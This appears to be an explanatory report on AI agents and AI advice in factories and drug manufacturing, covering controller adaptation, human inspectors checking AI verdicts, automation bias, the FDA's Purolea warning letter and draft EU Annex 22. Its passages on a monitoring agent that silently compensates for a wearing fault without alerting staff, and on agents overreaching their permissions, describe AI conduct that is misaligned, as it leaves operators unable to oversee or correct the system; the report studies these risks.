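A simulation can be wrong about the size of an effect or leave the effect out altogether. The tension between two rollers depends mainly on the difference in their speeds:

change in tension per second ≈ (stiffness ÷ length) × (speed of second roller − speed of first roller)

In the test, the "real" line had a web stiffness of 2,200 newtons and 1.2 metres between rollers. If the second roller runs one millimetre per second too fast, the tension rises by about 1.8 newtons per second. The researchers deliberately gave the simulation the wrong values, 2,400 newtons and 1.0 metre, so the same speed error raises the simulated tension by 2.4 newtons per second, 31 percent faster. A controller designed for the simulation would therefore be tuned to a stronger response than the web on the "real" line gives.

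In the simulation, the controller the agents selected had a tracking error of 0.38 newtons. When the researchers first ran it on the "real" line, in a test where the target tension of one section jumped from 20 to 44 newtons, the error was 2.36 newtons, about six times as large. The adaptation agent reduced the error to 1.43 newtons in the first round and 1.04 in the second, 56 percent below the starting point. In a second test, where the speed of the web increased tenfold, three rounds of adaptation cut the error by 82 percent, from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons.

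Li and colleagues compared these results with model predictive control, a standard method that uses a model to plan a short way ahead. Its errors were 1.62 and 1.01 newtons, smaller than those of the agents' controller before adaptation but larger than those of the final version. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents could correct their settings after seeing the line's response, while the paper describes no such adjustment for the standard controller. The paper also gives only one error figure per controller in each test, doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary, and doesn't name the language model.

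The "real" line was itself a simulation, although the abstract describes validation on a "lab-scale" system. Tests on physical hardware are still to come. Both simulations used the same equations with different parameter values, so the experiment shows that the agents can correct for wrong parameters, but not what happens when the equations leave something out. The model assumes, for example, that the web never slips on a roller. If oil on a roller made a real web slip, the simulation would still predict a good grip, and a change that causes more slipping might pass the simulated test.

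On a physical line, poor settings might also produce scrap the whole time the agents are correcting them, because the adaptation agent would learn from the web's response to those settings. In one of the paper's examples, the agent works from a two-second test run. At the test's starting speed of one centimetre per second, two centimetres of web would pass in that time, compared with ten metres on a line running at five metres per second.

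The monitoring agent may leave maintenance staff unaware of a developing fault. When performance deteriorates, the system first tries to adjust the controller. If this works, the agent records the likely cause for future maintenance, and it sends an immediate alert only if the adjustment fails. If a bearing is wearing out, the system might compensate several times and keep the product good until the bearing is close to failure and adjustments no longer work. Staff would have had earlier warning only if they had been reading the log. A factory could instead alert them after the first adjustment, even when the product is still good.

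### A design that didn't fit the factory

A model also overlooked physical limits in product design, outside the production line. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published in November 2026, describes how the company uses its models for mechanical and electronic engineering. In one project, GPT-6 Astra designed the case, circuit board and software for a device that lets people talk to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. People made no direct changes to the model's work.

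Two employees completed the design with Astra in less than a week, and a contract manufacturer made a small batch of prototypes in under a month. But according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra did not consistently account for the manufacturer's capabilities, the required tolerances or the details of assembly. The device would need several rounds of review and revision before production.

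If a design allows a variation of 0.02 millimetres but the manufacturer's process varies by 0.1 millimetres, many of the parts won't fit together, even if they fit perfectly on a screen. An agent on a production line could make the same mistake by choosing a temperature that the oven can't hold steady. The agent needs data on what the machines can do, including how they have worn since installation.

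OpenAI also reports that a newer internal model scored 0.875 on an engineering benchmark, compared with 0.594 for Astra. The benchmark tests whether a model can reconstruct three-dimensional parts and assemblies and identify connections on a circuit board. A higher score is useful, but it doesn't show that a design suits a particular manufacturer's equipment.

### From hours of testing to months of production

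Test rigs let researchers create a fault and repeat it under the same conditions. In a working factory, false success reports from a conveyor might be rare, and staff would struggle to compare three ways of organising agents from a few such incidents. Rigs are especially useful for ruling systems out. For example, an agent that fails to deal with a simulated broken conveyor in half its attempts isn't ready to handle a real one alone.

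Success on a rig is weaker evidence. Judging by the average times, all 270 runs in the Siemens simulation took only about 20 hours in total, while the first continuous run of Yokogawa's column controller lasted 840 hours. The simulated factory also started each run afresh, whereas a real one accumulates dirt, wear and small adjustments by workers.

Slow changes can also mislead an agent without causing an obvious fault. Suppose a controller holds the measured tension of a web at 30 newtons, but the sensor's reading drifts 0.1 newtons further below the true value each week. After 20 weeks the true tension is 32 newtons, while the screen still shows 30. Li and colleagues plan to update their simulation with recent operating data during scheduled downtime, but data from this sensor would carry its error into the simulation. Someone would have to check the sensor against a separate measurement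 to find the error.

The language model may also change during those months. Xia warns that further training can alter a model's behaviour in every situation, including those the training data didn't cover. A factory with an evaluation set of past cases could rerun it whenever the model or its instructions change, as long as the factory keeps those cases out of the training data.

None of these experiments measured how many defective products would reach customers over several months or included the people who would have to catch the agents' mistakes. Xia and colleagues recommend requiring a supervisor's approval for an imperfect agent's commands, but didn't test how often supervisors would reject the wrong ones.

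## Experiments with factory inspectors who receive AI advice

The best factory evidence on how often people reject an AI system's wrong advice comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. In the summer of 2021, workers there inspected pictures of circuit boards, each with a quality score from an AI program. Some workers also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the picture led to the score. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues found that workers with heat maps made far fewer mistakes (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024).

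### Two hundred boards in 35 minutes

The researchers used pictures of 200 boards of four types. 172 boards were good, and 28 had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The program compared each picture with pictures of good boards and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the program could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong. As in their normal work, they also had a reference picture of a good board. They had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject all 200 boards.

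The researchers randomly assigned workers to see the score alone or with a heat map, in which bright colours marked areas that looked different from a good board. Everyone saw the same scores, so the heat maps probably caused any difference between the groups.

All 56 available workers on one shift took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time, one who approved every board and one who did far worse than the rest of the group. The remaining 48 averaged 13.8 years of experience. Twenty-two saw only the score and 26 also saw heat maps.

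The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

The program alone correctly judged 169 of the 172 good boards and 26 of the 28 defective ones, so its balanced accuracy was 95.6 percent. The table compares the program with the two groups of workers, in percent.

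| | Program alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6 | 88.6 | 96.3 |
| Defective boards rejected | 92.9 | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| Correct advice followed | – | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| Wrong advice overruled | – | 86.4 | 96.9 |

Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the rejection rate for defective boards by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board.

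### Why workers with only a score did worse than the program

Of the program's 200 verdicts, 195 were correct. The workers who saw only a score did not trust the program too much. On average, each worker fixed about four of its five mistakes, but also overruled 6.5 percent of its correct verdicts, which added about 13 new mistakes. Workers with heat maps fixed nearly all five and added about three.

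Nineteen of the 26 workers who were given heat maps had a higher balanced accuracy than the program. As a group, the workers rejected almost exactly the same share of defective boards as the program, but they wrongly rejected fewer than one good board each on average, while the program wrongly rejected three.

Workers with heat maps caught nearly all the defects the program had missed, but they approved about 7 percent of the defective boards it had correctly flagged. Workers with only the score approved at least 16 percent of those boards. Allowing a person to overrule a rejection can therefore let through defective boards that the program alone would have stopped.

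The figures for wrong advice come from only five boards, two on which the AI missed defects and three that it wrongly rejected. Excluding workers also affects the results somewhat. In a supplement to their preprint, Senoner and colleagues show that the improvement in defect detection falls to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant if they keep the one very weak performer, who had heat maps. With all 56 workers, the improvement is 11.6 points and significant. One of the researchers received funding from Siemens.

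Every group at Siemens worked with AI, but when the researchers repeated the task with 430 people recruited online, they included a group without it. These non-experts rejected 54 percent of the defective boards without AI, 66 percent with the score, and 78 percent with both the score and heat maps. The advice helped them, but they would have done even better by always following it.

In another experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. With heat maps, they followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but the radiologists overruled 50.8 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 57.7 percent without heat maps. Their results may differ from those of the Siemens workers because the workers could compare a marked component with the reference picture, while healthy lungs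 vary too much for this kind of comparison. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when an inspector passes a bad board that the machine scored highly. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an inspector scraps a good board because the machine flagged it.

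In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) used a simulated AI system, which let them control its mistakes. In their second experiment, 30 people from a university's participant pool had five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a fractured one. They always saw the AI's verdict first. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

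When the box was on the real fault, the error rate fell from 32.7 to 1.9 percent. When the AI correctly reported a fault but the box was on an intact bar, the error rate rose from 29.3 to 54.1 percent. Eye tracking suggests that it rose because many participants checked the marked bar, saw that it was fine and passed the whole mould. With a misplaced box, participants looked at the real fault in only 54 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent without a box.

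When the AI missed a fault altogether, participants also missed it 43 percent of the time without boxes and 51 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their error rates on false alarms were below 10 percent. A person can dismiss a false alarm by checking one bar, but has to search all 81 bars to find a missed fault.

Overall, the boxes cut errors by about half, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because most boxes were in the right place. At these error rates, boxes would reduce escapes among the faults the AI detects unless more than about 55 percent of the boxes were misplaced. But the extra escapes from misplaced boxes would mostly involve faults that the system locates badly, so a customer might receive the same kind of defect repeatedly.

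Highlights can also affect decisions that have no single right answer, such as whether a slightly damaged chocolate bar is good enough to keep. Müller and Knoll found in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* that heat maps made people discard more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, obvious ones. This happened only when people relied on the heat map without looking at the original picture.

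The wider research is mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that heat maps and similar overlays can improve performance, but often have no effect or make it worse. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which fits the good results at Siemens. Many of the other studies used online workers, who had little reason to check carefully.

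### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to doubt that even experts will remain good at this. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, including some of the hardest work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault and taking over when the automation fails. Oppermann and Diamond (2025) describe a similar shift in industrial quality control, where people increasingly make decisions, define corrective actions and refine inspection criteria.

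Operators who watch a process instead of controlling it lose their manual skills through lack of practice. They also miss the chance to learn how the process behaves by adjusting it and seeing the result. An operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect, and may not know whether the original fault or the correction is causing an odd response. Such an operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

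Citing earlier studies, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. And if a firm uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions, so Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

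The Siemens experiment suggests that "impossible" is too strong a word for the task of checking a more accurate system in visual inspection. Workers who saw heat maps corrected nearly all of the program's mistakes, even though the program was more accurate than colleagues who saw only a score. A person can usefully check a more accurate system if its mistakes differ from their own and the evidence is easy to see. The chocolate experiment gives some support to Bainbridge's broader concern, because participants did less of their own searching when the system marked a location.

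Indirect evidence suggests that checking AI advice depends on skill. When both groups saw the same scores and no heat maps, Siemens workers overruled 86 percent of the wrong advice and the non-experts overruled 66 percent. Differences in motivation could explain part of the gap.

None of these experiments tested whether skill fades over the years. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Workers with almost 14 years of experience on average may likewise have skills that their successors will lack. Researchers could test whether skill fades by having inspectors work with AI for a year or two and then inspect without it.

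Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Inspectors could similarly judge some boards before they see the score. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that deciding first also reduces over-reliance on the AI.

### What happens to 10,000 boards

The value of a human check also depends on which boards the person sees. Suppose a line makes 10,000 boards and 1 percent are defective, so 100 are bad and 9,900 are good. A model catches 95 percent of the defects and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good boards:

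missed defects: 100 × 0.05 = 5

false rejects: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 198) = 32 percent

About two in three flags are therefore false, even though the model is quite accurate, because good boards are so much more common than defective ones. Suppose a person who examines a board recognises 90 percent of defects and wrongly rejects 2 percent of good boards. The table compares the average results of three ways to use this person with those of the model alone.

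| Arrangement | Boards examined | Escapes | Good boards rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 5 | 198 |
| Person examines only flagged boards and can clear them | 293 | 14.5 | 4 |
| Person examines every board, and either can reject it | 10,000 | 0.5 | 392 |
| Person approves every board but examines one in ten | 1,000 | 4.55 | 217 |

A person who sees only flagged boards can't reduce escapes, however skilled they are, because the five missed defects never reach them. They add escapes when they clear bad boards, 9.5 of them in this example. If they cleared real defects as often as the Siemens workers did, total escapes would be about 12 with heat maps and at least 20 without. But they also rescue 194 good boards, so the review is worthwhile if an escape costs less than about 20 times as much as rejecting a good board. The factory could also give the cleared boards an electrical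 test before shipping them.

Checking every board independently nearly eliminates escapes, but at five seconds per board it takes about 14 hours, compared with 24 minutes for the flagged boards alone. The estimate of 0.5 escapes also assumes that the person finds defects the model missed as reliably as any others. In the chocolate experiment, participants with highlights missed 51 percent of the faults that the AI had missed. At that rate, 2.5 defective boards would escape. A defect hidden under a chip would always escape.

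A person who mostly defers to the model prevents fewer than one escape per 10,000 boards, although the release record shows that they approved every board.

### Approving an agent's work

An engineer who approves an agent's proposal often has to check a chain of steps instead of a picture. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked the work of an agent that uses a computer to answer questions. When they were shown a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the answer. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. An agent on a production line should still state its assumptions, but this may not lead to better decisions.

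Confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses a Siemens heat map to test explanations written by a language model, but measures perceived understanding and trust. An inspector could feel they understand a heat map better and still miss the defect.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some evidence for Panigrahi's claim that too many requests lead users to approve by reflex. User review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents that work with computer files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Because these figures cover only reported cases, they don't show how common the problem is.

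People may also be least reliable when the AI's confidence is low, which is when many firms want an agent to ask for help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants shown the model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

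### What an approval is worth

An approval is useful evidence only if people approve correct proposals much more often than wrong ones. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's proposals are wrong, or 20 in every 1,000. The last column of the table shows how many of every 1,000 approved proposals would be wrong if people behaved as they did in the experiments.

| Reviewers | Right advice approved | Wrong advice approved | Wrong per 1,000 approved |
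|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 0.6 |
| Siemens workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 3 |
| Non-experts, score and heat map | 95.2% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Non-experts, score only | 92.9% | 34.2% | 7 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 12 |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 12 |
| People answering low-confidence questions | 77.0% | 61.0% | 16 |

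An approval from an experienced inspector with a heat map and a reference picture is therefore strong evidence. When the person can't easily check the answer, an approval reduces the error rate only from 20 to 16 per 1,000. Approving an agent's diagnosis of a worn stencil is probably closer to the second case, unless the engineer measures the stencil. The first two columns also supply two of the values in the earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile. The chance that the reviewer catches a mistake was 97 percent for Siemens workers with heat maps, but only 39 percent for the low-confidence questions.

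### Rare defects, long shifts and production pressure

All these rates come from short tests in which mistakes were common. At Siemens, 14 percent of the boards were defective, and in the chocolate experiment two-thirds of the moulds had a fault. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people to judge 18 actions by an agent, 7 of which went beyond what it should have done. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common than in normal work, but expect little effect on their findings because both groups saw the same boards. This is reasonable for comparing the groups, but it doesn't mean workers would catch 97 percent of the program's mistakes in ordinary production.

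In the Siemens test, about one in 86 boards that the program passed was defective, so a worker who took five seconds per board would see a defective one about every seven minutes. In the example with 10,000 boards, they would see one every 2.7 hours. About one in three flags in that example would mark an actual defect, compared with 26 of 29 at Siemens. Inspectors who see mostly false flags may start to dismiss the correct ones.

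The Siemens task took only about 17 minutes, at five seconds per board, so it shows little about how inspectors perform late in a night shift. Time pressure may also matter, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, concludes from earlier studies that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task and setting.

Participants also had less at stake than an operator does. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), managers from manufacturing and related industries made decisions with AI support, but their bonus for good performance was at most £1.50. The 80 people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) were unpaid volunteers who each approved or denied 12 of an agent's actions. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant, but many of its 92 participants were engineering students.

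Rejecting advice in a factory is also often more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A factory could reduce this problem by making rejection as quick as approval and not counting justified stops against an operator's output.

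A factory can measure its own inspectors' performance under these conditions, and draft European guidance on AI in medicine manufacturing would require drug makers to monitor operators' performance. Rechecking a random sample of passed boards is inefficient. In the example, a sample of 500 would have only a 23 percent chance of containing at least one of the five missed defects. The earlier test with planted mistakes also suits inspection, if quality staff include some defects that the model passes and remove the planted boards before shipping. If inspectors caught nine in ten planted defects at the start of a shift and six in ten at the end, the factory would know that it needs shorter shifts or a second test.

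## A drug maker that relied on AI agents to write its procedures

Unlike the inspectors in these experiments, who looked at what the AI produced, Purolea Cosmetics Lab failed to review documents that its AI agents wrote to govern production, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Purolea makes homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected the plant from October 28 to 30, 2025, and set out its findings in a warning letter to the owner on April 2, 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

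A warning letter tells a firm which rules FDA believes it has broken and asks for a response, in this case within 15 working days. It is neither a fine nor a court ruling, but if the firm doesn't correct the problems, FDA may seize products or seek an injunction.

### What FDA found at the plant

Most of the letter concerns problems unrelated to AI. The investigator saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that exposed production to the outdoors when open. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes. It also failed to properly test its ingredients, including some at risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. It relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Two of its products, labelled for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

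Purolea told the investigators that, to comply with FDA's rules, it had used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits a product must meet, such as limits on its strength. A procedure describes how to do a task, such as cleaning a mixer. The master production record is the recipe for a product, which staff copy for each batch and fill in as they work, so a mistake in it can affect every batch.

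The FDA doesn't quote any of these documents, and redactions apparently hide the agent's name. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called the AI's work "completely inaccurate", but the letter doesn't identify a specific error in any draft.

The letter does describe an omission by the AI agent. Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, a set of tests to show that a process reliably makes good product. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner replied, in the letter's paraphrase, that the agent "never told you it was required". Some commentaries, including *FDA's First cGMP Enforcement Action On AI Misuse In Drug Manufacturing* (Hotha, 2026), have since presented this paraphrase as a direct quotation from the firm.

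By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs, but some of its products were still on the market and had not expired. FDA asked how the firm would verify that these products met their specifications. It also set a condition for any future use of AI in work covered by good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules for making medicines. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent used for that work.

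### The quality unit's legal duties

Section 211.22 of eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) gives the quality unit, there called the quality control unit, the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, unfinished materials and finished drugs. A separate section, eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

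FDA based its main objection to Purolea's use of AI on section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule applies whether an employee, a consultant or an AI agent wrote the draft. FDA therefore needed to show only that nobody had reviewed the agents' procedures as the rule requires, not that the procedures were bad.

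The letter also cites section 211.100, which covers written procedures for production and process control. The departments concerned must draft, review and approve these procedures and any changes to them, and the quality unit must then review and approve them. Staff must follow the procedures, and the firm must record and justify any deviation.

### Process validation

FDA cites section 211.100 for the missing process validation as well, although the word "validation" doesn't appear there. Section 211.110 of the eCFR requires controls that "validate the performance" of processes that could make the product vary. *Process Validation* (2011), FDA's guidance for industry, defines validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product."

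Testing the finished product is not enough, because a laboratory can test only a few samples. Suppose a firm fills 5,000 tubes of cream from one batch, and 1 percent of them contain too little of the active ingredient because the mixer leaves a corner unstirred. If the laboratory tests ten tubes, the chance that all ten pass is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Nine out of ten such batches would therefore pass. To validate the process, the firm would run the mixer at the planned speed for the planned time, sample the mix in several places, including the corners, and check that the ingredient is evenly spread. CfPIE's *FDA Process Validation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a training provider's guide, divides validation into three stages. The firm designs the process, tests whether the design is reproducible in practice, and keeps checking that the process remains under control.

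A review of the agents' drafts might not have revealed that this work was missing. A reviewer can find a wrong mixing time by reading the master record, but has to know the rules to notice that a programme of tests is absent. In the chocolate experiment, some participants missed a fault even with the broken bar in front of them. Richardson suspects that nobody at Purolea knew enough about GMP to recognise when the AI was wrong. If so, their signatures would have formally met FDA's condition without making the drugs any safer.

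Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) recommends that firms gather approved source documents before asking AI for a draft, and that they never use AI to establish the factual or procedural basis of a GMP document. An expert then compares the draft with the sources and with the site's actual process. For a firm like Purolea, the sources would have to include the regulations and FDA's guidance, which are both free online.

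The eCFR text also requires staff to be trained in GMP and consultants to have enough education, training or experience to advise on their subject. A firm must record each consultant's name, address and qualifications. Purolea's agent did some of a consultant's work, but these requirements are written for people and give no way to judge an agent's qualifications. FDA recommends that Purolea hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production.

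### A new violation, or an old one?

Commentators disagree about how much the case has to do with AI. Hotha, who runs a consulting firm for drug makers, writes that FDA treated AI misuse as a "stand-alone" deficiency for the first time. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA issues first cGMP warning letter citing AI misuse in pharmaceutical manufacturing* similarly describes it as a "named" deficiency. The warning letter's passage on AI has its own heading, "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing", and FDA criticises "overreliance" on AI as well as the missing review.

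The rest of the letter supports this reading less. FDA lists three numbered GMP violations, and the AI passage follows the third without its own number. The third violation is the quality unit's failure to do its job, and the AI passage relies on the same two sections of the rules. FDA had no AI-specific provision to cite, as the law firm AGG points out in *Won't Get Fooled Again*. If an untrained employee had written the procedures and nobody had reviewed them, Purolea would have broken the same rules. Hotha also accepts that FDA applied existing requirements.

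Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that Purolea had no functioning quality unit and that everything in the letter about AI is "downstream" of that. This explains most of the findings. AI wasn't the reason there were insects in the plant, and a working quality unit would have stopped the release of untested batches. FDA also sent a warning letter to Safrel Pharmaceuticals in New Jersey because it had no quality control unit in any part of its manufacturing, according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China, and the US for GMP issues*. Nichols's advice to set up a proper quality system before using AI is sound, though it also suits the business of his employer, Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-system software.

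But AI may have mattered more than "downstream" suggests. A firm that couldn't write its own procedures would once have had to hire someone who could, and that person would probably have mentioned validation. An agent can supply a full set of professional-looking documents to a firm that doesn't understand them. Without agents, though, Purolea might have copied templates from the internet and missed the requirement anyway. The letter doesn't describe how the firm worked before it used agents, so we can't tell from it whether they made the difference.

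Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, sees automation bias as the deeper problem. This could well be true of a firm that reviews its AI's drafts. At Purolea, the simpler explanation is that nobody properly reviewed the drafts and the owner didn't know the law.

FDA's condition for the future goes further beyond the old rules than any other part of the letter. Section 211.22(c) requires approval of procedures and specifications, whereas the condition covers "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" that helps with GMP work. Taken literally, the condition would require clearance for an agent's suggestion to lengthen a mixing time, though an employee could suggest the same thing to a colleague without involving the quality unit. The condition also requires a human reviewer. Section 211.22 doesn't contain the word "human", presumably because nobody thought it necessary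 in 1978. A firm that had a second AI agent approve the first one's drafts would fail the condition. Nichols is therefore closer to the truth about what Purolea did wrong. Hotha has a point about what FDA now expects, although a letter to one firm doesn't create a rule for others.

### Writing a procedure and running a mixer

The agents described in the letter wrote documents. FDA doesn't report that any of them controlled equipment or decided whether to release a batch, so the case is limited evidence about agents on a production line. A quality unit can spend a day reviewing a master production record before the first batch, but nobody could review every valve setting from a controller like the one at Yokkaichi.

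Section 211.68 of the eCFR text fits such a controller better. It allows drug makers to use computers and automatic equipment in production if they routinely check the equipment under a written programme. They must also check a computer system's inputs and outputs, and how thoroughly depends on the system's complexity and reliability. Only authorised personnel may change master records. Automation can replace a person in some tasks. Normally one person adds an ingredient and a second verifies it, but if automated equipment adds the ingredient, one person to verify it is enough. FDA didn't cite section 211.68 against Purolea.

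Suppose an approved procedure lets the operator mix a cream for 18 to 22 minutes, depending on its temperature. If an agent chooses 21 minutes instead of 20, the firm could plausibly treat this as automatic control within the procedure. If the agent chooses 25 minutes, the firm must record and justify a deviation. The quality unit must approve any change to the permitted range, such as extending it to 25 minutes, before the agent makes it. In every case, the quality unit decides whether to release the batch.

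Read literally, the condition in the Purolea letter would require a person to clear even the change from 20 to 21 minutes. FDA probably didn't intend this, since its examples of GMP work are developing procedures and specifications. But the letter doesn't distinguish between an agent that drafts a document and one that adjusts a machine, so a drug maker that wants to use the second kind can't tell from the letter whether a person must clear every adjustment.

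### FDA's plans since the letter

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts the Purolea letter as the fourth FDA letter to mention AI. The earlier ones dealt with whether AI products were medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), and this was the first about a company's use of AI to comply with the rules. FDA does not seem to have issued another letter about AI in drug production since.

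Hotha argues that FDA has moved from educating the industry and setting expectations to enforcement, but the agency's plans suggest that it still has expectations to set. In February 2026, the *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) from FDA's drug centre listed "AI and ML Quality Considerations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing" among the draft guidance planned for that year, though the list doesn't commit the agency to publishing anything. In July the centre added a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. Neither document appears to be out yet.

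FDA's existing papers leave much of the subject open. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023) is a discussion paper and expressly not guidance. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is final guidance, but for medical device makers. FDA's January 2025 draft on AI in regulatory decisions is closer to the subject because, as DLA Piper (2025) explains, it covers steps that firms take to comply with GMP. However, Pharmaceutical Technology notes that the draft isn't about GMP documents and, as a draft, isn't for implementation.

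Staff changes at the FDA could delay the new guidance. Commissioner Marty Makary, who had promoted AI across the agency, and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh have both left, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has said that AI remains a top priority. European regulators already have a draft on AI in medicine manufacturing.

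## Draft European guidance on AI in medicine manufacturing

The European draft, called Annex 22, would become part of the EU's guide to GMP, which inspectors use to judge drug plants. Inspectors from across Europe wrote it at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) together with PIC/S, an association of medicine inspectorates that extends well beyond the EU. While revising Annex 11, the guide's rules for computerised systems, they decided to give AI its own annex, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The European Commission published the draft in July 2025 and took comments until October 7. Firms that export medicines to the EU are expected to follow the guide wherever their plants are, as Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*.

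### Which models the draft covers

The consultation text of PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to machine learning models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, meaning they no longer learn once in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. Models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications."

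A camera program with fixed parameters meets both conditions. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi could meet them too, if its policy no longer changes and the same readings always produce the same valve settings. The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from critical applications. It doesn't contain the word "agent", as Drapeau notes, but an agent built on a language model falls under the same exclusion. A drug maker therefore couldn't let an agent like NVIDIA's decide whether a batch is good.

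Firms may still use language models in non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff must be responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose. The draft calls this arrangement human-in-the-loop.

Whether a use is critical depends largely on the word "direct", which the draft doesn't define. Releasing a batch is clearly critical. The production records that Purolea's AI agents wrote are harder to classify. They affect every batch, but the quality unit is supposed to review them first, so a firm could argue that the agents' impact is only indirect. The same argument would make almost any use non-critical as long as a person approves the output.

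The draft clearly excludes language models, but its reason is less clear. It presents the exclusion as a consequence of its rule on deterministic output, yet an engineer can make a language model much more repeatable by having it always choose the likeliest next word. Because the draft excludes language models by name, even a perfectly repeatable one would apparently remain excluded.

### What the process expert answers for

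For the models it does allow, the draft gives the main responsibility to a process subject matter expert, someone who knows the production step the model will assist or automate. Clause 3.1 makes this expert responsible for an adequate description of the model's intended use. The description must include the common and rare variations in the model's inputs, its limitations, and any inputs likely to cause wrong outputs. Clause 4.2 also makes a process expert responsible for defining the acceptance criteria, the scores the model must reach in testing.

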